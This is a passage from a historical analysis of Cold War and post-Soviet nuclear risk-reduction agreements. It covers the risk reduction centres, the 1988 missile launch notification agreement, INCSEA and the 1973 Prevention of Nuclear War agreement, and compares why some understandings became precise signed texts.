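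Several American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the plan to keep Congress from influencing the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov doubt this. CIA reports from the time record that American negotiators suggested various roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted that they handle only nuclear matters.

Those reports are good evidence about the range of notices, but joint staffing seems to have had opponents in both capitals. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit : Treaty Is Ready--but Centers on Risk Reduction Are Not* (1987) describes the Pentagon as "downright hostile", and American negotiators told the paper that Soviet officials feared the centre in Moscow would expose state secrets. Because both governments feared spying, their negotiators had little reason to push for a jointly staffed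 centre. The cuts most weakened the protection against third parties, the senators' original worry. The 1987 agreement would have helped the two governments identify a disguised attacker only by letting them send each other voluntary messages.

### How the centres came to open

Three months after the signing, neither centre existed. American agencies had argued for months over which of them would house the American centre. The Pentagon hosted earlier communications links, but it did not want the centre because Soviet liaison officers would have to visit. The Soviet Union had not told the United States where its own centre would be.

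The INF Treaty, which the two leaders signed on 8 December 1987, gave both governments a reason to set up the centres quickly. It eliminated ground-launched medium-range missiles, and each side had to send the other large amounts of data about where its missiles were and when it would destroy them. In late November, once it was clear that the centres would handle this data, the Americans finally agreed to put theirs in the State Department. Colonel General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet Defence Ministry told Warner that the centres would be "monitoring the heartbeat of this treaty".

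The White House (1988) warned in a February directive that the first treaty notices might fall due within one day of the treaty's entry into force. The directive put an official of Assistant Secretary rank in charge of the US centre, with a staff director from State and a deputy from Defense, and required State to keep a 24-hour watch. Fitzwater announced in a statement that Shultz and Shevardnadze would cut the ribbon at the State Department on 22 March. The link between the US and Soviet centres went into operation on 1 April, with its Soviet end in the Ministry of Defence.

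### What happens to a message

The centres used much of the same equipment as the Hotline, which by then used fax. Under the agreement's second protocol, messages travel over one Intelsat satellite circuit and one Soviet Statsionar circuit. Each circuit can send and receive simultaneously at 4,800 bits per second, enough to fax an ordinary page in roughly a minute. The encryption works as it does on the Hotline. The United States sold the Soviet Union the equipment, so both ends used matching machines.

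The operators arrange each fax transmission over an *orderwire*, a typed link that runs alongside the fax. An operator in Washington can use it to tell Moscow that a two-page notice is coming and then ask whether both pages are legible. This check is useful because a fax machine can report a successful transmission even when the received page is unreadable. The orderwire uses the same encryption as the fax, and a printer keeps a copy of everything the operators type.

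The agreement's first protocol leaves the two sides to agree on the scope and format of notices. Once they have done so, officers fill in the same headings every time and translators see the same phrases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that such notices are in effect authorized in advance, so nobody has to telephone a superior before sending one. By contrast, the Pentagon needed the president's approval for a leader's message on the Hotline.

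In 2023, staff at the American centre translated each incoming message immediately and passed it to the agencies that needed it. They tested the line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end, and also exchanged service messages about maintenance. The tests would quickly reveal a broken circuit or an unstaffed desk in Moscow, but they can't show whether a message will reach the people who need it after it arrives.

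That last step is especially important for a missile launch, because the officers watching the warning systems are the ones who need the notice. The Soviet centre was in the same ministry as those officers, but the American centre had to send the notice from the State Department to the Pentagon. This may be one reason the White House wanted a deputy director from the Defense Department.

In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union, or about five a day. According to the Acronym Institute page on the centres, their founders expected occasional messages to clear up a misunderstanding. Most of the traffic instead concerned inspections, missile movements and other treaty business. The volume shows that the link worked, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence on whether it prevented a crisis.

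The centres' communications are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The U.S. Department of State, quoting Reagan's directive, describes the channel as "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private". This confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the centres performed.

### Old notices in a new channel

The first protocol requires the governments to use the centres to send two kinds of notice, both of which they already owed each other.

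From 1988, each government could send the launch notices required by Article 4 of the Accidents Measures Agreement to a single centre that was always staffed. Before then, it could send them by any suitable means, so a notice might have reached a diplomat who did not know which officer needed it.

The other notice sent between the centres covers missile launches under Article VI of INCSEA. It identifies the hazard as a missile, which INCSEA's public warnings do not, so the protocol made an existing warning more useful to the other side's warning officers without changing INCSEA.

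The protocol omits the 1971 duties to report a possible nuclear detonation or an alarm in a warning system. This is surprising, since Blechman and Krepon had called the centres a natural extension of the 1971 agreement. The most likely explanation is that the two governments could already send these messages over the Hotline, using the 1976 codes. Such messages could also require a decision from the head of government, and the centres had no role in managing a crisis.

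A government can still send other messages through the centres "as a display of good will". It might, for example, explain a computer fault like the one of November 1979 after correcting it. This would be quieter than a meeting between an ambassador and the Secretary of State, but it would be voluntary.

Article 2 of the agreement lets the two governments change the list of notices as they reach new agreements. They could therefore add a duty without building another channel, and they used the provision within months.

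### Taking the launch notice out of START

At the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) in 1982, Reagan had proposed advance notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch. The idea raised little controversy. By the spring of 1988 both delegations had put very similar language into their joint draft treaty, but the two sides were still far apart on other parts of it and did not sign it until 1991.

In mid-May 1988, two weeks before the Moscow summit, the Americans suggested signing the launch provision on its own, and their negotiator in Geneva gave his Soviet counterpart a draft. The Soviets accepted the idea on 29 May and handed over their own draft, which was very close to the American one, according to the Reagan Library. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the final text on 31 May.

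The delegations had spent years on the wording, so two days is a misleading measure of how hard the agreement was to negotiate. They had the summit as a deadline and the centres as a channel.

The agreement covers "any launch" of an ICBM or SLBM. It exempts no launch because of its purpose, direction or distance, though it doesn't define the two kinds of missile. It does not mention shorter-range missiles or rockets built only to carry satellites. The text published by the U.S. Department of State sets out the rest:

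- The notice must arrive at least 24 hours in advance and give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.
- For a launch from land, the notice names the area from which the missile will fly. For a launch from a submarine, it only has to name a sea or bay, or one quarter of an ocean.
- The notice gives the impact area in geographic coordinates, either as points on its boundary or as the centre and radius of a circle. The launching side decides how large the area is.
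- A notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned date. The launching side does not have to report a postponement within those days or a cancellation.

The loose rule for submarines protects the secrecy of their location, which is their main defence. A quarter of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres, roughly four times the area of the United States. A warning officer who sees a missile rise from that area can match it to the notice, but the notice would be nearly useless for finding the submarine before the launch.

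The four-day period allows for the delays that weather and technical faults often cause in tests. Requiring a new notice for every delay would have led to more messages and more chances to miss one. The drawback is that the receiving side is left with some uncertainty about when the missile will fly.

### Which launches the earlier rules missed

SALT II would have filled some of the gaps in the 1971 and 1972 agreements if it had entered into force, but its launch rule also had gaps. The table compares the four rules.

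| Planned launch | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | INCSEA, 1972 | SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Launch notification agreement, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ICBM that stays over national territory | No notice | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| Several ICBMs that stay over national territory | No notice | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| One ICBM that leaves national territory towards the other side | Notice | Public warning if it endangers ships or aircraft at sea | Notice | Notice |
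| One ICBM that leaves national territory in another direction | No notice | Public warning if it endangers ships or aircraft at sea | Notice | Notice |
| An SLBM launched at sea | Notice only if it flies towards the other side | Public warning if it endangers ships or aircraft | No notice | Notice |

SALT II would have exempted single ICBM launches that stayed within the launching country's territory. The Soviet Union was wide enough to test an ICBM over its own land, from its western or central ranges to the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east. American tests usually flew from California to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, so most of them would have required notice, while a Soviet missile launched on its own to Kamchatka would not. The 1988 agreement required both countries to give notice wherever the missile flew.

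The 1988 agreement also removed the need to decide whether a missile was flying "in the direction of the other Party". A missile from California to the Marshall Islands, for example, travels west across the Pacific, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it fits that description.

SALT II would have required notice well in advance but, like the 1971 agreement, did not specify a number of hours. The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice.

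### One test launch, step by step

Suppose the US Air Force plans to test an ICBM without a nuclear warhead on Tuesday 14 March 1989, firing it from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards the Marshall Islands. The launch is invented, but the base, route and procedure are realistic.

The notice might contain this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of missile | ICBM |
| Planned date | 14 March 1989 |
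| Launch area | Vandenberg Air Force Base, California |
| Impact area | A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around 9° north, 168° east |

The notice doesn't have to state the hour of launch, the model of missile or the purpose of the test. Because it gives only the launch date, a careful planner would count back 24 hours from the earliest time the missile could fly that day. To leave a margin, the Air Force gives the details to the centre in Washington on Saturday, and the centre sends them to Moscow on Sunday.

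The American operator types a short message on the orderwire to say that a launch notice is coming, then faxes the notice in English. The operator in Moscow confirms that he can read it. Soviet staff translate it and pass it to the officers who run the warning satellites and radars. The United States separately warns ships and pilots to avoid the area where parts of the missile will fall.

On Tuesday a faulty valve stops the countdown. The Air Force repairs it and launches on Thursday 16 March. It sends no second notice because the first is still valid. If the repair had taken until the following Monday, the Air Force would have had to send a new notice at least 24 hours before launch. If it had abandoned the test, it would not have had to send anything, and Soviet officers would have seen no launch.

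Soviet satellites probably detect the heat of the rocket on Thursday, and the officers compare its launch site and path with the notice. A single missile rising from Vandenberg and heading for the Marshall Islands matches the notice, but several missiles rising from other bases on a course over the Arctic would not.

The announced impact area therefore limits an attacker's ability to use a false notice as cover. Officers told of a test might hesitate for a minute or two, but a missile aimed at Moscow would soon leave the path to the Marshall Islands. The agreement does not forbid a very large impact area, however, and that would make it less useful to compare the missile's path with the notice.

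If the test missile left its course and headed towards Soviet territory, the launch notice would no longer be enough. The United States would have to consider using the Hotline to send ATOM 444, the 1976 protocol's code for a failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon.

### Why a launch is easier to report than an accident

The 1988 agreement settles nearly everything that the articles on accidents and alarms leave open. Every ICBM or SLBM launch requires notice, so no official has to decide whether a launch is serious enough to report. The agreement also specifies the notice's deadline, contents and channel. But the consequences of failing to give notice are as weak as in the earlier articles, because the agreement sets no penalty and offers consultations only "as mutually agreed".

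Because each side plans its launches, an ordinary officer can send the notice without involving the president or admitting a fault. The other country will soon have to send similar notices about its own tests.

The duty to give notice is easier to enforce because launches are hard to hide. A long-range missile produces a great deal of heat and rises above the atmosphere, where the other side's warning systems can detect it. Soviet satellites, by contrast, could not detect the training software on NORAD's screens in 1979. If one government launches a missile without notice, the other has its own evidence of the breach and can demand an explanation.

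This check lets the receiving side catch a missing notice, but it can't show whether a notice with no launch was for a cancelled test or was made up. A government could even keep a valid notice in place permanently by sending a new one every four days. That would obey the letter of the agreement, but the receiving officers would learn so little from the notices that each real launch would look almost as suspicious as before.

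Alberque and colleagues rank advance notice among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk, because an observer could mistake a test for part of a pre-emptive attack. The danger probably depends on when the test takes place. A single missile over a test range on a quiet day was never very likely to start a war, and one might object that the two governments agreed to report the events that needed it least. But officers who expect war may react badly to a missile they would have watched calmly a month earlier, and the agreement does not require either government to cancel a test during a crisis.

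Routine notices also changed how officers could interpret an unannounced launch. Before 1988, an unannounced Soviet missile might have been a test that Moscow had no duty to report. Once both sides announced every test, an unannounced missile was more likely to be an accident, an unauthorized launch or an attack. Officers who detected one would have more reason for alarm, and a government that had lost control of a missile would have only minutes to explain over the Hotline.

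## How understandings became signed obligations

Only one of the five agreements began as an informal political understanding between leaders that negotiators then turned into a binding text, and it did so only in part. The wording of the 1988 launch agreement came out of arms talks, where two delegations had been trading drafts for years.

### Five starting points

| Agreement | Informal starting point | What gave it urgency | Who negotiated | First proposal to signature | What fell away |
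|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Separate American and Soviet proposals inside the disarmament plans of 1962 | The Cuban Missile Crisis | Disarmament delegates in Geneva | April 1962 to June 1963, 14 months | The rest of both plans, including a line to the UN Secretary-General |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | A shared worry that surfaced in the early SALT sessions | No single event | A working group under the SALT delegations | Late 1969 to September 1971, under two years | Joint safeguards, limits on submarine patrols, measures against a third country's attack |
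| INCSEA | An American invitation to talks | Collisions from 1967 on, and a fast-growing Soviet fleet | Mostly naval officers | Spring 1968 to May 1972, four years | Fixed distances, rules for submarines |
| NRRCs | A Senate proposal, then a summit statement | The crises of autumn 1983, at least in Washington | Defence, White House and foreign ministry officials | May 1982 to September 1987, over five years | A multinational centre, joint staffing, plans for third-party attacks |
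| Launch notification agreement | Near-identical drafts in the START talks | The Moscow summit | START delegations | 1982 to May 1988, about six years | Nothing in the notice itself, but the rest of START waited until 1991 |

Of these agreements, only the one on risk reduction centres followed from a summit statement. The leaders issued that statement three years after the senators proposed the centres, and they promised only to study the idea. The statement probably mattered in Washington, because the Pentagon, which had called a centre premature, now had to help negotiate one.

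A weaker version of the claim fits more of the cases, but it can't explain why these negotiations succeeded. According to the history on FAS, a SALT working group on the Hotline reached "understandings" that became the formal 1971 agreement to add satellites. The naval delegations also signed an understanding in October 1971, seven months before INCSEA. These were drafts waiting for approval, a stage that every negotiation goes through, including the ones that fail.

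The Hotline, the accidents agreement and the launch agreement each began as a small part of a larger negotiation that was slow or stuck. The informal stage had left the two sides largely in agreement on that part, so they could sign it without waiting for the rest.

### Why a message needs a text

Thomas Schelling, the early advocate of a direct line, also argued that enemies can cooperate without signing anything. He and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which set out the standard American case for arms control. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes the book's starting point, a "mutual interest in the avoidance of a war that neither side wants". CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, summarizes their view that states could act on that interest through binding agreements or less formal measures. Schelling and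 Halperin did not treat the informal measures as preliminary versions of the formal ones. As Arms Control Wonk (2019) points out, they proposed no end state.

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) uses the nuclear testing pause of that time as its main example. Neither side had signed anything or gained a right to inspect. Each refrained from testing because it expected that if it resumed, the other would too. Schelling thought the pause might last, but the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961.

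He thought tacit rules had to be simple, because each side must work out the rule by watching the other. Two governments might maintain a ban on all nuclear tests this way, but probably not a ban on testing bombs of certain sizes at certain altitudes. He also mentioned lines that patrolling bombers did not cross, and an understanding about sharing the Pacific for target practice, which the Soviet Union had sharpened "by a process of nudging".

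These are all restraints, which a government can demonstrate by holding back and its rival can copy. But a government can't show by its behaviour alone that it will send the coordinates of an impact area 24 hours before each launch, in a format the other side's translators know. The five agreements mostly require messages, and two governments have to agree on the form of a message before either can rely on it. This is probably the simplest reason these subjects ended up in written texts.

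INCSEA's rules of conduct are the exception, since the navies might in principle have kept them tacit. In 1960 Schelling wrote that the two countries already refrained from harassing each other's strategic forces. He may or may not have counted aircraft carriers among those forces, but the harassment at sea in the following years showed that no rule had formed there by habit, so the navies had to write one.

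Schelling saw another advantage in written agreements. Two governments can sign clear terms without agreeing on principles or understanding each other's motives. An informal understanding depends much more on both governments having the same idea of what they are doing.

### Cuba, 1962: kept but never signed

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis is the best-known political understanding of the Cold War. In letters exchanged over a few days in October 1962, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy agreed not to invade once the United Nations had arrangements to ensure that the missiles were removed and not brought back.

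On 11 December Khrushchev asked Kennedy to have both sides record their commitments in documents and register them with the United Nations. His reason was that the Soviet Union had already carried out its half of the deal, visibly and ahead of schedule, while the American half was a promise about the future that no single act could fulfil. Kennedy answered that he needed assurance that the weapons would stay out of Cuba and that Cuba would not attack anyone in the hemisphere, and he left the wording to the delegates in New York. Fidel Castro had refused to admit inspectors, which made that assurance hard to get. The two sides had still signed nothing when Kennedy met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 9 January 1963, a meeting that the Wilson Center describes as in effect the close of the talks.

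The understanding survived anyway. A later American memorandum, which the State Department has published, calls it "an implicit one, which was never formally buttoned down". It adds that the missiles had been removed and had not returned, and that the United States had not invaded. In August 1970 Moscow told Washington that it was still acting on the understanding and expected the Americans to do the same. In a letter to a scholar, the State Department (1995) confirmed that the understanding was not legally binding, but said that the commitments had passed unchanged to Russia when the Soviet Union ended.

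Schelling's account explains this fairly well. Both restraints were all-or-nothing. American aircraft could photograph a missile site, and nobody could hide an invasion. Each government also had a strong reason to avoid a repeat of October 1962.

The scope of the deal was less clear. According to the 1995 letter, the Soviet commitment also covered the use of Cuba to support nuclear submarines. The 1962 passages reproduced in the memorandum do not mention submarines, so either the two sides added them later or Washington interpreted "offensive" to include them. A signed text might have settled the question in 1962, or disagreement over it might have kept the two sides from signing.

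### Fissile material, 1964: two speeches instead of an agreement

On 9 March 1964 President Johnson proposed to Khrushchev that they jointly announce cuts in the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. They announced the cuts on 20 April. According to the Office of the Historian, Johnson ordered a further reduction in enriched uranium production over four years. Together with earlier cuts, this would lower American output of enriched uranium by 40 percent and of plutonium by 20 percent.

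Khrushchev was less exact. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, sent shortly before the speeches, he promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors but gave no figure for uranium. He meant to base the Soviet cut on what all the NATO countries produced, and he complained that he knew nothing of French plans. He also described the new measure as one "it is now possible to consider agreed". Johnson (1964) said of the speeches, three days later in *The President's News Conference*, that they were not "a new international agreement or contract of any sort", and he called the policy "restraint by mutual example".

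The two men had exchanged letters and fixed a date, so this went beyond tacit bargaining, which *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) defines as influencing another state through behaviour rather than diplomatic exchanges. But their understanding had no legal force. In *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, Kartchner and Pitman (2002) treat legal force as the real difference between formal and informal agreements, because an informal agreement can be written down in detail and still not be legally binding. They argue that informal agreements suit governments that want to keep their flexibility, face obstacles at home, or expect circumstances to change.

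Johnson also gave up little with his cut, since he described the material as "unneeded". A binding version would have required Moscow to name a figure, and each side would have wanted to see inside the other's plants. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) recounts how presidents from Eisenhower onwards tried and failed to get a treaty ending this production. The speeches were therefore a substitute for a signed agreement, and they did not lead to one.

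### One summit, two kinds of text

Four days after Warner and Gorshkov signed INCSEA at the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev adopted a declaration called the Basic Principles of Relations. The two countries promised in the declaration to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations", but it doesn't define a confrontation or specify how to handle one.

American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* reports that the Soviet side drafted the Basic Principles and the Americans accepted them without significant changes, and judges that the document obscured the rivalry's central conflicts. The naval delegations, by contrast, had argued over distances, submarines and aircraft for eighteen days of formal talks. In Schelling's terms, they agreed on conduct without agreeing on principles. The leaders could easily agree on the Basic Principles because the document left every such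 argument about conduct for later.

Both governments nevertheless presented the declaration as a sort of charter for détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. It may have helped build domestic support for that policy, but it contained no instructions that a captain or duty officer could act on.

### The duty to consult, and the October war

The 1973 agreement came closest to the path the claim describes. At the end of the same Moscow summit, the two sides exchanged general ideas about preventing nuclear war. The White House and the Kremlin discussed them for a year, and on 22 June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) in Washington. Its preamble cites the Basic Principles. Moscow had hoped for a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, but Washington would not give one.

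Under Article IV, if relations between the two countries, or between either of them and others, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict", they "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations". The United Nations Treaty Series (1974) prints the text, so this pact received the registration that Khrushchev had wanted for the Cuban settlement.

Article IV contains three of the seven parts a reporting duty needs: a deadline, a trigger, and a threshold, which depends on the word "appear". It doesn't specify who judges the risk, what the two sides must tell each other, or what happens if one of them refuses. Unlike the 1971 agreement, which names the Hotline, it also doesn't identify a channel.

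Kissinger reportedly said in 1969 that only the Middle East, Vietnam and Berlin seemed likely to cause a nuclear confrontation. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question* quotes him and notes that by June 1973 the two governments had agreements on Vietnam and Berlin, while the Middle East had only an uneasy cease-fire.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Moscow armed both countries and had some warning of the attack, but it did not urgently consult Washington to try to prevent the war. It is arguable whether Article IV required it to, since a conventional attack did not obviously carry a nuclear risk on its first day. Nixon and Kissinger, who had to defend détente at home, were not inclined to press Moscow on the matter.

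The nuclear risk came later, when Israeli forces kept advancing after the Security Council had called for a cease-fire. On 23 October Brezhnev protested over the Hotline. His message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon answered at 1:10. Nixon wrote that, as he understood it, the Egyptians had broken the cease-fire, but he promised to insist that Israel respect it.

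A much harsher letter reached Washington at ten the following night. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that both countries send troops to Egypt and warned that he might otherwise have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He appealed to an "understanding" that the two would act jointly, but did not mention the agreement the two countries had signed four months earlier.

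Twenty minutes after the letter arrived, Kissinger was on the telephone with Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff. They agreed that Moscow was exploiting the Watergate scandal, which had left Nixon facing impeachment. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the refusal had to shock the Soviets into dropping their plan. He and other senior officials then raised American forces to Defcon 3, a heightened nuclear alert. America's allies had no advance notice and complained about this at NATO, according to documents at the National Security Archive.

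The next day Brezhnev replied that he had sent 70 people to Cairo to observe the cease-fire and would gladly have them work with American observers. Dobrynin reported in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973) that Kissinger was clearly satisfied, having hoped for such an answer but not been completely sure of it.

The leaders wrote to each other within hours, so either could claim to have consulted, but Johnson and Kosygin had also written to each other in 1967 without any duty to do so. In 1973 Brezhnev made his threat and Washington ordered its alert without either side consulting the other first. An article summarized by Russia Matters argues from newer evidence that Soviet conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management" and not an attempt to subvert American influence. If that is right, American officials mistook poor crisis management for a deliberate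 plan, a mistake that urgent consultations were supposed to prevent.

There is little evidence that the agreement restrained leaders during the crisis, and Kissinger himself later wrote that it had achieved little that was positive. A defender could answer that the worst of the crisis passed within a day, and that a general commitment may restrain leaders without leaving a trace in their letters. The agreement did create new diplomatic work. In *Soviet Activities on the U.S./Soviet Agreement for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Iklé warned Kissinger that Moscow was approaching other governments about joining, perhaps to isolate China.

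### Six conditions

Six factors might explain why some understandings became useful signed obligations: a narrow subject, equal exposure to the danger, technical negotiators, low cost, a deadline for signing, and no need for inspection. The table gives rough judgements of the nine cases on each factor. In the negotiators column, "partly" means that diplomats or political officials shared the work with specialists.

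| Case | Narrow subject | Equal exposure | Technical negotiators | Low cost | Date to sign by | No inspection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Signed, precise |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Signed, precise in places |
| INCSEA, 1972 | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed, fairly precise |
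| NRRCs, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Signed, precise |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed, precise |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Unsigned, kept |
| Fissile material, 1964 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the speeches | No | Unsigned, announced |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed, vague |
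| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed, vague |

A signing deadline seems overrated. The Hotline and the accidents agreement had no obvious deadline, while both vague texts were prepared for a summit. Officials preparing for a summit are under pressure to produce something for the leaders to sign, even if it contains no real commitments. Being easy to carry out doesn't distinguish the useful texts from the vague ones either, and it can be a bad sign, because a text may be easy to carry out only because it requires nothing.

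Whether both sides were equally exposed and whether compliance required inspection better distinguish the understandings they signed from those they left unsigned. In the Cuban settlement, the Soviet Union removed its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade, and Kennedy wanted inspections in Cuba, which Cuba refused. When the two governments announced cuts in fissile material production in 1964, neither could inspect the other's plants, and Khrushchev did not accept that Soviet output should be compared with American output alone.

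Agreements can do without inspection for different reasons, however. Missile launches need no inspectors because satellites and radars can detect them. The 1971 duty to report a false alarm needs none only because neither government insisted on knowing whether the other was complying. Negotiators can always remove the need for inspection by asking for less assurance of compliance.

The precise texts differ from the vague ones in having narrow subjects and technical negotiators. It is hard to say which matters more, because the two usually occur together. Governments send naval officers to discuss ship handling but would not send them to draft principles of peaceful relations.

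Schelling doubted narrow agreements because he thought a smaller measure was more likely to favour one side, whereas the biases in a large package tend to cancel out. The fissile material cuts fit his worry, and Khrushchev tried to widen the exchange by suggesting mutual troop withdrawals from Germany. The five agreements avoided this problem because each was close to even on its own. Both countries had radars, missiles to test and ships that might collide. A narrow subject probably helps only when the agreement is close to even in this way.

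### Successes chosen with hindsight

These five agreements are in the sample because they succeeded, and some of the features they share will be coincidental. Adding four more cases helps a little, but those are famous and were also chosen by hand. Proposals that officials dropped after one meeting leave few records, and they may have been just as narrow and cheap as the Hotline.

Comparing proposals within a single negotiation avoids some of this difficulty, because the governments, the year and the state of relations are the same. The American programme of 1961 listed "failure of communication" alongside observation posts at air bases and railway centres, and the two sides soon agreed on a communications link but not on the posts. They also dropped the joint safeguards and patrol limits in SALT, and joint staffing in the 1980s. Many of the dropped proposals would have let one side watch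 the other from inside or limited where its forces could go. This comparison is better evidence about inspection and burden than a count of the five signed agreements, though a sceptic could still object to the choice of proposals.

At the Moscow summit of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) and the Basic Principles of Relations in the same week. Détente and the summit deadline applied to both, so they can't explain why INCSEA gave crews rules to follow while the Basic Principles contained none. The difference more likely came from the subject of each agreement and the people who negotiated it.

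The conditions explain timing much less well. A direct line was as narrow and cheap in 1961 as it was in 1963, and the subject of the naval talks was the same when Moscow ignored the invitation as when it accepted. The Cuban crisis and the growth of the Soviet fleet changed what the governments wanted. The conditions are also not enough to produce an agreement. In 1983 the Pentagon proposed a link between the two militaries that was narrow, technical and fairly cheap, and that needed no inspectors, but Moscow showed little interest.

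Political mood is the most serious rival explanation. The two governments signed all five agreements in 1963, 1971–72 and 1987–88, when their leaders wanted something to show for better relations. Perhaps leaders in that mood sign whatever is easiest, and the six conditions describe what is easy. A small counterexample is the July 1984 agreement to add fax machines to the Hotline, which the two governments reached when relations were still poor. But improving a link they both already used was easier than agreeing to build one.

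## How the agreements fared after the Soviet Union ended

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia took its place in the five agreements. Russia Matters lists the Hotline, the Accidents Measures Agreement, INCSEA and the NRRCs as still in force in January 2020, and a Russian official said in 2026 that the launch notices were working too. By then the INF Treaty and New START, which had limited the two countries' missiles, had ended.

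### A notice that reached the wrong ministry

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists followed an established procedure and told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, for reasons that are still unknown, so the radar crews were not expecting the rocket they saw. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. He and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that a Russian president would use to order a nuclear strike.

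Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe this as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far, although in their account the leaders were some way from deciding to fire. They also argue that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible, because the centre was inside the Defence Ministry and already handled American launch notices. But an officer there would still have had to pass the notice to the radar crews.

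### The alert of 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces to Defcon 3, as it had during the October 1973 war. It wanted to tell Moscow why, but the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, sent the explanation through the risk reduction centres. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote his message: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

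None of the five agreements required Armitage to send this message. The attackers had used airliners, so there was no nuclear incident to report and no missile launch to announce. It was a voluntary message, which the 1987 agreement allows, and he sent it on a day when another channel had failed.

It is hard to say how much the message mattered. Relations were fairly good, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush with an offer of help. The Russian government would probably not have mistaken the alert for preparations to attack even without the message. In October 1973 the United States could not honestly have reassured Moscow this way, because that alert was directed at the Soviet Union.

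### Cyber incidents and the 2016 warning

In 2013 the two governments decided to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. The reason, according to a White House fact sheet quoted by Russia Matters, was the danger that "a misunderstood cyber incident could create instability or a crisis". The centres suited this work because they were already staffed around the clock. The two countries also set up a working group and planned for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical data on threats.

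The quoted passages describe an exchange of information to build confidence. They don't specify which events either side must report or how serious an event must be. An officer who detected a suspicious intrusion could therefore use the line, but had much less guidance about when to use it than the 1988 agreement gave an officer planning a missile launch.

The centres carried very little cyber traffic. Figures that the American centre's director gave to Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 12,900 messages under New START. The 26 include messages under a separate arrangement of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and most European countries. The OSCE arrangement was first used in 2020, after the SolarWinds intrusion into American networks, which Washington blamed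 on Russian intelligence. Perhaps few cyber incidents were open to dangerous misunderstanding, or perhaps neither government wanted to discuss them.

The best-known cyber message is President Barack Obama's warning to Putin in October 2016 not to use hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters says Obama used the Hotline, while other accounts say the warning went through the centres. The centres are more likely, because the two governments had chosen them for cyber matters three years earlier and because people often call any direct line to Moscow "the hotline". This is an inference, however, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov do not mention the warning when they discuss the centres' unscheduled messages.

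Whichever line carried the warning, Washington was telling Moscow to stop something it believed Moscow was doing deliberately. The fact sheet gave the line a different purpose, which was to clear up misunderstandings by letting one government ask the other about a puzzling event or explain one of its own. A channel set up for that has no special power to make a government stop a deliberate act.

By then, Washington and Moscow had already suspended the cyber working group and a broader working group on arms control in the crisis after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

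### The navies, and a new set of rules over Syria

In 2012 American and Russian delegations celebrated INCSEA's fortieth anniversary at the Naval Observatory in Washington, where John Warner, who had signed the agreement, shared his memories. Winkler expected no similar celebration for the fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Winkler thought the invasion had strained relations enough to justify withdrawing from INCSEA, but he argued against doing so. The negotiators had written the rules for tense periods, when one crew's mistake could look like an act of war. Much of INCSEA's success in the 1980s depended on the two navies' yearly review meetings. Winkler did not say whether the navies were still holding them in 2022, so it is uncertain whether the meetings survived either Ukrainian crisis.

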